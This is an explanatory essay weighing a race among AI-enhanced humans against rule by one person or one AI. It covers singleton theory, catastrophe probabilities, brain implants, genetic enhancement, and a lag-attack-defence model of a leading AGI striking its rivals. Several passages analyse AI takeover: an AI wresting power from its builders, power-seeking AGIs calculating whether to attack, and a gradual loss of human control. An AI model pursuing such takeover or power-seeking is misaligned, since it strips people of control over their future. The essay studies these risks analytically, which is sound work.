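# Is a race among AI-enhanced humans safer than rule by one person or one AI?

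## The three futures being compared, and who prefers which

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among the companies trying to build it. Whoever directs such a system could gain great power over everyone else, and so could the system itself. Some people want to spread the technology widely, so that many people and groups enhanced by AI can keep one another in check. Others expect that competition to end in war or a single winner, and ask whether one authority, human or artificial, would be less dangerous.

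The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In a multipolar world, such as the present one, several actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

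### The three futures

In the first future, many enhanced people and groups compete. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes the friendliest version. In this version, everyone has a personal AI agent that works around the clock on their health, money and projects, and a few people with such agents can run a sizable company. Everyone who owns a computer system has the same AI security skills as its attackers, and several AI laboratories build models with different values that check each other. States and armies would also compete in this future, with far more computing power than any private person.

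"Enhanced human" covers very different kinds of people. A person who directs AI agents has the same brain, and the extra thinking happens in a data centre. Zuckerberg's essay is about this kind of person. A brain-computer interface connects a person more directly by passing signals between brain and machine, and Elon Musk's case for merging with AI concerns this kind of enhancement. Drugs or genetic selection would improve the brain itself. AI agents spread as fast as software does, while implants require surgeons and a genetically selected child takes about twenty years to grow up.

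In the second future, one person or group rules, usually after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sketches a scenario in which a nuclear-armed state secretly reaches superintelligence, finds itself far ahead of other countries, and becomes the dominant power. Such a state could then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force, which Amadori and colleagues describe as the way to make the lead permanent. A situation that nobody can change any longer is called a lock-in. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton stable for ever.

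In the third future, one AI rules. People might put it in power deliberately through a handover, giving AI systems the final say over how society is governed, or it might take power from the people who built it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a company or state holds a decisive advantage only as long as it controls its own AI, so a race can end with no human winner. Daily life under an AI ruler could look like almost anything. Bostrom imagined one that its subjects would hardly notice, because it enforced a few background conditions and otherwise left people alone. The introduction to an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025 describes a much darker version, in which a handful of superintelligent systems would control the robot armies and the information that people see.

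The border between the second future and the third is blurry. A dictator in 2040 would presumably rule by means of AI, so the two futures differ in who prevails when the dictator and the AI disagree. Bostrom's "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent, could count as either. The word "aligned" is also ambiguous. An AI is aligned if its aims match what people want from it, but the definition doesn't specify which people. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant. Zuckerberg means alignment with each separate user, and he denies that any single system could be benevolent to everyone.

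### What counts as a catastrophe

"Safer" means less likely to end in catastrophe, which here means that humans go extinct or that nearly all people lose any say over their future for good. The second part of this definition follows Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which treats the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as the key risk. Carlsmith adds that the number of AI systems responsible makes no difference, so a multipolar world can suffer a catastrophe even if there is no war and no single winner. A thousand rival AIs that bargain and fight among themselves, with humans left out, would be as bad in this respect as one AI that had conquered the world.

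Under this definition, a war that killed a billion people would not be a catastrophe if the survivors kept their societies and could rebuild, so competition looks better than it would if we counted deaths. An AI that kept everyone healthy and rich but never again let them decide anything would count as a catastrophe. Readers who would be content under such an AI would have reason to rate the danger of a ruling AI lower than the definition implies. But the definition only requires that people keep "any say", so a ruler who made most decisions but whom people could still remove would not count as a catastrophe.

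### Who prefers which

In July 2026, Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, compared "Singleton" and "Plural" futures and firmly preferred the plural one, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He expects it to be messy and puts the burden of proof on those who would concentrate the technology. In *Plural AI*, an interview published in November, Naam (2026) called concentration of power the greatest risk. He said he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

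Zuckerberg's position is close to Naam's. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Wall Street Journal opinion, 28 July 2026), he asked who will have access to superintelligence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he proposed that prosperity comes from empowering individuals and safety from a balance of power. The August essay makes the same case at greater length. His company plans to supply the personal agents, so he has a commercial stake in the answer.

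Bostrom has made a qualified case for a good singleton because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot. In the same note, he wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that if one goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. He also thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, a forecast that people sometimes mistake for a recommendation.

Others would build no superintelligence, at least for now. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, reproduces a public statement that calls for prohibiting it until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, so for them it hardly matters who would hold it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply that one could "equally maintain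 that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

### Why a single gamble and a yearly risk need different sums

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. A patient who chooses dangerous surgery takes the risk once, while a patient with a slow disease faces a risk every year. That distinction also applies to the question of human extinction, but the paper's conclusions do not, because it counts only the interests of people already alive, for whom the disease includes ordinary ageing and death.

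Risk researchers separate state risk from step risk, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom. State risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. The standard example is an asteroid strike. Step risk comes from a transition, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classifies the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Rule by a single winner is mostly a step risk, because much depends on who or what takes power, and a lock-in then preserves the result, good or bad. A balance among rivals is mostly a state risk, because war remains possible for as long as the balance lasts.

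The sums for a state risk are simple. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works with a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and so to a probability of about 11 per cent. With a constant yearly chance h, the probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T:

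| Yearly chance h | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 39 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 92 per cent | 99 per cent |

Over fifty years, a balance with a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster is about as dangerous as a ruler with a 39 per cent chance of being disastrous. Over ten years, the balance is much safer. Anyone who calls one future safer than the other is assuming a length of time, usually without saying so.

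The number of actors also matters. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the example of 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of bringing down civilisation. Together they produce a yearly risk of about 0.3 per cent, which gives civilisation a median life of 231 years. If three million people had the same ability and the same chance of using it, the median would fall below three months. This calculation assumes that defences stay fixed as the number of attackers grows. Naam replies that wide access strengthens defenders too.

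The yearly risk, h, also doesn't have to stay constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the risk over all future time comes to only about 14 per cent. A balance can therefore last if it steadily grows safer, but it will eventually fail if the yearly risk stays fixed, however small that risk is. But rivals in a balance keep training stronger models, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assigns a step hazard, a one-time risk, to each advance because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. A yearly figure for h has to average over these one-time risks, so it will be too low for a year in which capability jumps.

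In *the polarity problem draft*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein weigh the two kinds of risk in worlds ruled by one superintelligence or by many. They tentatively judge that many would be safer for humanity. But they concede that if lasting conflict among the AIs is likely enough, people might do better to take the one-time risk of a single AI.

### How c, h and r fit together

A race and a singleton are not clean alternatives, because a race can produce a singleton. Zuckerberg grants this in his August essay. An AI that improves itself on a fraction of the world's computing power could, he writes, conceivably end up with more effective intelligence than everyone else combined. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to own enough computing power to keep up while they direct most of it to people's own goals. The comparison therefore needs three numbers:

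- c is the chance that the race ends with one winner.
- h is the yearly chance of catastrophe while a balance lasts.
- r is the chance that a single winner's rule is a catastrophe.

```
The race begins
 |
 |-- chance c: one side wins and forms a singleton
 |      |-- chance r: its rule is a catastrophe
 |      '-- otherwise: people keep some say over their future
 |
 '-- otherwise: a balance of power holds
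        '-- each year: chance h of catastrophe,
            or else one more year of balance
```

The value of c depends on the lag (how far in time a follower trails the leader) and on the offence-defence balance (how hard it is to attack compared with defending). It also depends on whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, makes a small lead grow. The value of h accounts for war between rivals, attacks by a malicious few, and the slow loss of human control as competitors leave more and more decisions to machines. Human and AI winners need separate estimates of r.

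Much of the expert disagreement is about these values. Amadori and colleagues sort the experts into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to overpower all others while keeping control of its own AI, so their c is high and the winner is human. Believers in the extinction doctrine agree about the speed of progress but expect humanity to lose control, either suddenly to one system or gradually to many, so they put r or h close to certainty. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect much automation but no extinction and no weapon that lets one side prevail over everyone, so their c and h are both low.

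Over T years, the chance that a race leads to catastrophe is

c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − h)^T).

For an authority that people set up without a race, the chance is r. If r is the same in both cases, the race is safer whenever the risk from T years of balance is less than r, and c affects only the size of the difference.

But r is probably not the same, because a winner who cut corners on safety and struck first may well rule worse than a body that governments negotiated in advance. Bostrom similarly argues that a singleton created beforehand could share wealth more evenly than one formed by whoever got ahead. As an invented example, the chance of catastrophe might be 50 per cent under the winner of a race, 30 per cent under a negotiated authority, and 10 per cent over the whole period of a balance. If c is 20 per cent, the race carries an 18 per cent risk and is clearly safer than the negotiated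 authority. If c is 80 per cent, the race's risk rises to 42 per cent and the negotiated authority is safer, even though the balance itself is just as peaceful as before.

The formula also assumes that the outcome of the race is settled at the start. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* allows that a multipolar world may still become a singleton later, when power shifts among the rivals. People in such a world would face the yearly risk for as long as the balance lasted, perhaps thirty years, and then r as well.

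## Decide whether enhanced humans can keep up with AI systems

If enhanced humans fall so far behind their own machines that they add nothing, the race is really between AI systems with human owners, and c and h should describe those systems. One way to judge whether people still contribute is to imagine removing the person from a team of one person and many AI agents. If the team's work gets worse, the person is still competing. If the work is just as good and gets done faster, the person is only slowing the team down, and sooner or later some rival will work without one.

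### Musk's argument for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has made the best-known case that people can avoid becoming passengers. He put it together over about three years. In a film clip that Fortune (2016) published that August, he worried less about an AI with a will of its own than about one that follows the will of whoever set its goals. By April 2017, when Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* set out his plan at great length, he feared both. The argument runs as follows:

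1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and warnings will not stop people from building it.
2. Whoever gets it first could take over the world. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes his reasoning from a 2018 documentary: an evil human dictator eventually dies, but an AI would not, so nobody could ever escape its rule.
3. Many people should therefore hold the technology. Musk's comparison is with Superman, who is no threat if everyone comes from his planet, but is a serious one if he is alone and has Hitler's personality.
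4. Wide ownership is not enough, because AIs with many owners could still turn against people. Their actions have to follow from human will.
5. How closely they follow it depends on the speed of the connection. A person typing with two thumbs is so slow that the AI will "go by itself".
6. Billions of people should therefore have a fast link from the brain to a personal AI that feels like part of them. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, a report on a November 2018 interview, he called this a "democratization of intelligence" that would keep governments and large corporations from monopolising it.

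The third step also explains why Musk co-founded OpenAI, which originally meant to publish its research for anyone to use. TIME's piece on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk presents OpenAI and Neuralink as answers to the same worry. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reports that in July 2019 Musk described Neuralink's purpose as curing brain diseases and ultimately securing humanity's future "relative to AI". Timing was also part of the plan, because he didn't want superintelligence to get far ahead before people could merge with it.

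The fifth step is the weak one, because a fast connection to an AI doesn't by itself give a person control over it. The interface Musk wants would carry signals into the brain as well as out of it. Wait But Why, which is very sympathetic to him, points out that a hacker could use it to change someone's vote without the person noticing, and a superintelligent AI at the other end of the link could presumably do the same. People catch bad advisers partly by remembering that the advice came from somebody else, which they couldn't do if they experienced the AI's conclusions as their own thoughts.

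Somebody also has to make and maintain the implants. Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* objects that Musk can't be trusted with the technology. The objection applies to other companies too. If a single company ran the implants of a billion people, merging with AI would concentrate the power it was supposed to spread.

When his interviewer pointed out that a linked brain would still think far more slowly than a computer, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". That may be a good reason to develop implants, but it is not a reason to expect people who have them to keep up with AI.

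### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, now runs SSI, a company that aims to build superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he arrived at the same remedy from a different worry. He asks what happens to people later, in a world where things have gone well. An immortal dictator is not his main concern here, because he thinks it most likely that several very powerful AIs will appear at about the same time.

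In that world, everyone might have an AI that earns money for them and argues for their interests in politics. Now and then it sends its owner a short report, and the owner tells it to keep going. Sutskever says the owner is "no longer a participant" and calls this a precarious position. Political arrangements are eventually replaced, and someone who has only been reading reports is in a weak position when that happens. His example raises a difficulty for Zuckerberg's proposal because the owner ends up in this position even though the personal agent works as intended.

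Sutskever's solution, which he says he doesn't like, is for people to become part-AI through "Neuralink++". A person would then understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in the AI's situation. Musk hopes that merging will prevent a takeover, while Sutskever wants it to keep people involved even if no takeover happens.

Sutskever's remedy needs the most difficult kind of connection between a brain and the internet. Naam, the science fiction writer who now argues for a plural future, described the stages of such a connection to Wait But Why in 2017. At the easiest stage, a fact would appear as text in the mind's eye. Later, the person would simply know it, as if from memory. At the hardest stage, they would understand a whole subject deeply, for instance by absorbing *Moby Dick* as though they had read it. Naam thought this last stage would take a very long time,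 if it ever came.

### What implants can do in 2026

An accident in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, paralysed from the neck down. Ashlee Vance describes in *The Merge* how, in January 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Arbaugh, who had been tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth, can now move a cursor by thinking about it.

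Neuralink's implant turns the brain's signals for intended movements into computer commands, which is a long way from giving someone an AI's understanding. More than thirty people have taken part in the company's studies so far. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reported in late November that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to begin its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. Hollie Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to test the implant is not approval of it, and that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or when the study will end.

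Competitors are at earlier stages. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026 to connect people with AI and "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", which sounds more optimistic than Musk's case. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors in the field expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who regards phones as a barrier between people and the power of AI, has joined Subsense, a start-up that wants to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Subsense was experimenting on mice and showing visitors a non-working mock-up of a cap.

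Funding for human enhancement is also small. Patel said in his interview with Sutskever that AI investment is 1 per cent of GDP. Even if he meant only American GDP, that would be about $300 billion a year, more than a thousand times what Merge Labs raised.

Speech implants are among the most impressive devices in the field. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, reports that people who had lost their speech are communicating at home at speeds approaching natural conversation, which is roughly 150 words a minute, or 25 bits a second at ten bits a word. This is a wonderful result for them, but it brings them close to the speed that most people already have.

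In a transcript on CEO Interviews, Musk gives figures of a few hundred bits a second for a human at peak and a trillion for a computer. If the human figure is 300, the computer is about three billion times faster, and it would still be about three million times faster than an implant that multiplied the human peak by a thousand. This comparison is unfair to people, because moving data isn't thinking and nobody needs to see everything a computer handles. Reading speed is a better test. A language model writes tens of words a second, while an adult reads about four. Someone in charge of a hundred agents, each writing forty words a second, could read about one word in a thousand.

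A brain implant would help humans keep up with AI systems less than Musk's argument suggests. It would let them send decisions to a machine without typing with their thumbs, but they would still need time to make those decisions.

Implants for healthy people also seem unlikely to arrive soon. In July 2019 Musk hoped to begin human tests in 2020, but the first operation came in 2024. In the same Axios report, Kenneth Shepard, who works on brain interfaces at Columbia University, called implants for healthy people a long shot in the near future, since regulators want benefits that far outweigh the risks of surgery. *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that Musk expects Neuralink to make it possible to copy a mind. A copied mind might run as fast as its hardware allowed, so this version of merging could avoid the brain's slowness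 altogether, but it is also the most speculative.

| Development | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | Sutskever, 2025: 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| Implants usable by people with no disability | Musk, 2017: 8 to 10 years | 2025 to 2027 |
| First implants for reasons other than disability | Naam, 2017: perhaps 50 years | about 2067 |
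| Moving a human mind into a robot | Musk, 2025: within 20 years | by 2045 |

Musk's 2017 forecast expires in a few months, and Neuralink is still recruiting patients with a fatal disease. Sutskever's range, by contrast, is hardly an enthusiast's guess, because he expects today's methods of building AI to "peter out". Superhuman AI will probably arrive before the implants, perhaps by decades. This could be wrong mainly if AI speeds up brain research, but then superhuman AI would already exist when the implants arrived.

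### The slow part of the team

Suppose a team has a 100-day project, with 90 days of work that an AI can do and 10 days of human decisions. If the AI does its part a hundred times faster, the whole project takes 10.9 days. A rival who lets the AI make the decisions too finishes in one day. An implant that doubled the speed of the human decisions would cut the first team's time to 5.9 days, still almost six times as long as the rival's.

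In general, if human decisions take up a share f of the original time and AI speeds up everything else by a factor of s, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/f, so a team that spends a tenth of its time on human decisions can never become more than ten times faster. The rival has no such limit, so keeping a human puts the team further behind as AI improves. The rival finishes about eleven times sooner than the team when the AI is a hundred times faster, and about a hundred times sooner when the AI is a thousand times faster.

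How much the slowness of human deliberation matters depends on the activity. A week of deliberation adds only 1 per cent to the two years it takes to build a factory, but an hour is too long to respond to a cyberattack that is over in ten minutes. People would probably keep up longest in slow physical work and fall behind soonest in fights between computer systems. This is a problem because safety in a multipolar world depends heavily on those fights.

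All this assumes that the AI decides as well as the person does. Sutskever thinks that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which means that they cope much less well with situations unlike those in their training. As long as that is true, a rival who removes the human from decisions loses some ability to handle such situations. But SSI is trying to fix this weakness, and Sutskever forecasts a system without it in five to twenty years, which would end the human advantage.

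Rivals could also agree to keep people in charge and all accept the delay. But outsiders can't easily verify that a person really made a decision. An approval given after an hour's thought leaves much the same record as one clicked without reading, so a rival could cheat to gain speed with little risk of being caught. This can start a gradual loss of human influence that nobody chose.

A person can keep up without an implant by not taking part in the work. An owner who sets the goals and steps in once a year barely slows the team down. The owner still competes in the sense that their wishes decide what the team does, but only if the AI is reliably aligned with them. This arrangement therefore depends on alignment and very little on bandwidth, though Musk treats the two as nearly the same problem.

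### Smarter people instead of linked people

Musk told Wait But Why that he had rejected genetics as too slow. Some people who worry about AI still want to raise human intelligence biologically, though mostly not to win a race.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on what he calls human intelligence amplification, has asked whether his field makes AI more dangerous. He uses the term for large gains, perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, most likely through genetic selection or editing before birth. He assumes that AI with general human-level abilities will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first.

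*HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025, gives his reasons for optimism. He begins with a reversal test. Making people less intelligent would presumably not reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best, so more intelligence probably helps. He adds that millions of geniuses curing diseases would weaken the main excuse for building risky AI. His more substantial argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. For example, anyone can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People may be unable to recover from a first mistake with superintelligence, so they need to work things out in advance. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger more vividly and stop.

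*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the reasons for pessimism. A shortage of new ideas holds back much of AI research, so extra geniuses would speed it up a lot. They would help regulation less, because persuading politicians mostly takes time and legwork. They might also help alignment less, because capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the results, while alignment researchers have to master a long list of constraints before they can start. Even if capabilities and alignment research sped up equally, dangerous systems would arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen also worries that people could become more capable without becoming wiser, like a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. On the reversal test, he notes that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change could do harm even if there is nothing special about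 today's level of ability.

He doesn't believe everything on the second list and still thinks enhancement would lower the risk. Much of the dispute is about what very clever people choose to do. In the discussion below the second essay, one reader points out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are working on the dangers of AI. This counts against the hope that intelligence alone brings good judgement about what to work on, though it isn't conclusive, since most of these people have other careers and may never have looked into the matter.

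Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower proposal in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book. They would slowly enhance a group of visibly altruistic researchers until they were one or two steps beyond Einstein, and give them years or decades to solve alignment inside a carefully designed institution. Yudkowsky and Soares think such people would be much easier to trust than an AI because they would still have ordinary human brains and emotions. They admit it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They also say the plan can't run alongside AI development, because even these researchers would lose a race against companies building unaligned systems, so its first step is to shut those companies down.

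This makes it a poor argument for a race among enhanced humans, although people sometimes use it as one. It describes a single selected team protected from competitors, which in some ways is closer to rule by a small group.

Genetic enhancement would also probably come too late to help humans compete with AI. According to a guess in another comment below Benson-Tilsen's second essay, $200 million to $1 billion might produce the necessary techniques in five to ten years. If the work began in 2026, the first children would reach adulthood between about 2051 and 2056, after Sutskever's range ends.

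### Who gets enhanced first

Musk promises a link to everyone who wants one, and Benson-Tilsen assumes open access to genetic enhancement, partly because he considers restricted access unethical and hard to enforce. His optimism depends on open access. In the first essay, he writes that a technology that empowers only a few people may help them escape everyone else's rules or tempt them to start breaking those rules. In the second, he adds that a large early group of enhanced people might stick together, share the same mistakes and persuade the rest of society to trust them too much.

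No technology reaches everybody at once, so the first users of an enhancement could turn their head start into a lasting lead. Implants don't yet allow this, because the first users are people with severe paralysis, and the device restores only part of what healthy people can already do. Implants would also take a long time to spread. Going from 30 users to 3 billion requires nearly 27 doublings, so even if the number doubled every year, it would not reach 3 billion until about 2053. Genetic enhancement might eventually produce an elite, but its members would take two decades to grow up, and rivals could respond during that time.

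AI assistants are different from implants and genes. The first people to use a new model are the employees of the company that trained it. They may have it for months before anyone else does, and they can run far more copies than any customer could afford and use them to help build the next model. Because of this access, the most enhanced humans for now are probably the people who run the leading AI laboratories. Anyone estimating c for the next couple of decades can therefore ignore implants and genes and look at how far each laboratory's internal systems are ahead of the best ones its rivals can use. A gap of a few months may be harmless, unless it grows or the leading laboratory can do something decisive before the others catch up.

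## Estimate whether the leader can strike before its rivals can defend themselves

A laboratory three months ahead could win the race outright if it needed a week to disable everyone else, but probably not if it needed a year. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their lag-attack-defence model to compare these times. They posted it as a draft for comment, and it seems never to have appeared in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's profile page, *Simon Goldstein*, lists it without a journal but names one for another paper by the same two philosophers.

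### The four times

The actors in the simplest version are two AGIs, which here means AI systems with general abilities that plan strategically and seek power. An AGI's takeoff begins when it comes into existence. It ends when the AGI is pursuing its goals on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which may happen before it is superintelligent. Four durations describe the race:

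- Takeoff time is how long this process lasts.
- Lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the follower needs, after takeoff, to plan and complete a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The race therefore ends with one winner if

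takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence,

which simplifies to

attack < lag + defence.

If takeoff takes both sides the same time, whether a week or ten years, it delays the attack and the defence equally, so it doesn't change how long the leader has to attack. If the follower's takeoff is longer, the difference adds to its lag. For example, a follower that spends two more months on safety tests gives the leader two more months to attack.

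The condition favours the attacker because the follower starts late. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the follower lags by 15 days, a defence that takes 20 days will be ready on day 35, which is too late, even though it takes 10 days less to prepare than the attack.

Bostrom thought that the course of takeoff does matter. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, and an AI needs the first nine months to reach the point where it mainly improves itself. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival gets to that point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that relative ability makes no difference in their model, where an attack always fails against a completed defence and always succeeds otherwise. But a defence that would stop an equal might be useless against a superintelligence. As an alternative, they suggest that the leader's chance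 of winning could be

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that leader and follower spend on the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage counts. A leader that spends twice as much wins 67 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 89 per cent if m is 3. In this version, the course of takeoff matters again.

### From rough beliefs to a probability

Nobody knows the lag, attack time or defence time exactly, but we can still estimate a probability by ranking the three from longest to shortest and deciding how likely each ranking is. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the lag probably lasts months, attacks and defences take days, and a defence takes about half as long as an attack.

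| Longest to shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One winner |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One winner |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One winner |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One winner |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

An attack that takes less time than the lag or the defence also takes less time than the two combined. The leader is therefore certain to win whenever attack time isn't the longest of the three. The four rankings where this holds have a total probability of 0.92.

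The estimate of 0.92 is a lower bound, because the leader can also win when attack time is the longest. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 51 days behind. Ignoring takeoff, the leader strikes on day 100, one day before the follower's defence is ready. The leader may therefore win in some of the remaining 0.08, so the chance of one winner is between 0.92 and 1. If a shortage of resources made both attacks and defences take 50% longer, the follower in this example would survive, because its defence would be ready on day 126 and the attack would come on day 150.

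The 0.92 mostly reflects the starting assumption that rivals trail by months while strikes take days, so treating it as a forecast would be a mistake. Someone who expected attacks to take a year and defences a month would put nearly all the probability in the last two rows, where the ranking is inconclusive.

The other method gives an exact figure. It treats each time as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty. The leader wins if lag plus defence time minus attack time is above zero. Take a mean lag of 15, attack time of 30 and defence time of 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. If the three times are independent, the leader's margin has

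mean = 15 + 3 − 30 = −12

standard deviation = √(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4.

To win, the leader needs a result about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.003. If the lag instead averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, the average margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and the leader is almost certain to win.

These answers are so extreme partly because the standard deviations are tiny. If the unit is days, a standard deviation of 3 means being about 95 per cent sure that the lag is within six days of the estimate, and nobody can forecast a technology race that well. Tripling all three standard deviations in the first case raises the leader's chance from 0.3 per cent to roughly 18 per cent, though such wide curves assign some probability to negative durations. The times are probably not independent either, since a breakthrough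 that speeds up attacks may also speed up defences.

### How long attacks and defences take

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that attacks will be quicker than defences. They rely on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, although defenders may gain it when both invest more.

Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. If each finds one, there is a 90 per cent chance that the defender missed the one the attacker found. If each finds nine, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the attacker found the one the defender missed. But if the defender finds all ten, the attacker has none left to use. When both sides search harder, the defender therefore gains little until it has found nearly all the flaws, which a superhuman AI might manage. Rivals with similar AI models would also tend to find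 the same flaws, which helps the defender.

Even if extra resources speed up attacks more than defences, defences could still be quicker. For example, the resources could cut the time an attack takes from 300 days to 100, and the time a defence takes only from 50 days to 40. The draft's conclusion that attacks will be quicker therefore doesn't follow from the attackers' larger gain.

There is also evidence that serious cyberattacks take a long time to prepare. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that states establish access to each other's critical infrastructure during peacetime, which makes sense if they need to start early. One suggested explanation for Russia's limited cyber offensives in 2022 is that its attackers had too little notice of the invasion of Ukraine. Defenders can also share what they learn, while attackers who share a technique risk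 revealing it to their targets.

The attack time in the model starts only after takeoff, so earlier preparation can shorten it. A leader that had already broken into its rivals' systems might need only hours. Defenders can prepare early too, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that engineers do so by finding and patching weaknesses in their AI systems. In the example with an attack time of 100 days, two days of such work would have saved the follower.

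Some defences don't need an AGI. A company can keep copies of its model offline in another country, and a government can keep missiles on submarines. If such a defence works, the follower's lag doesn't matter, because the follower was protected before the race began. Anyone making this estimate should therefore first ask which attacks the existing defences wouldn't stop.

### Whether the leader would attack

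In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh the possible outcomes. If p is its estimated chance of success, it attacks when the expected value of attacking is higher than the value of leaving its rival alone. Rearranged, the condition is

p > (value of not attacking − value of failure) / (value of victory − value of failure).

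Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If failure means nuclear retaliation, valued at −1,000, the chance must be above 96 per cent. The two philosophers think failure would typically be only somewhat worse than not attacking, so they expect attacks unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They suggest raising the penalty through trade that a failed attacker would lose, or designing AIs to care less about the distant future so that they value victory less.

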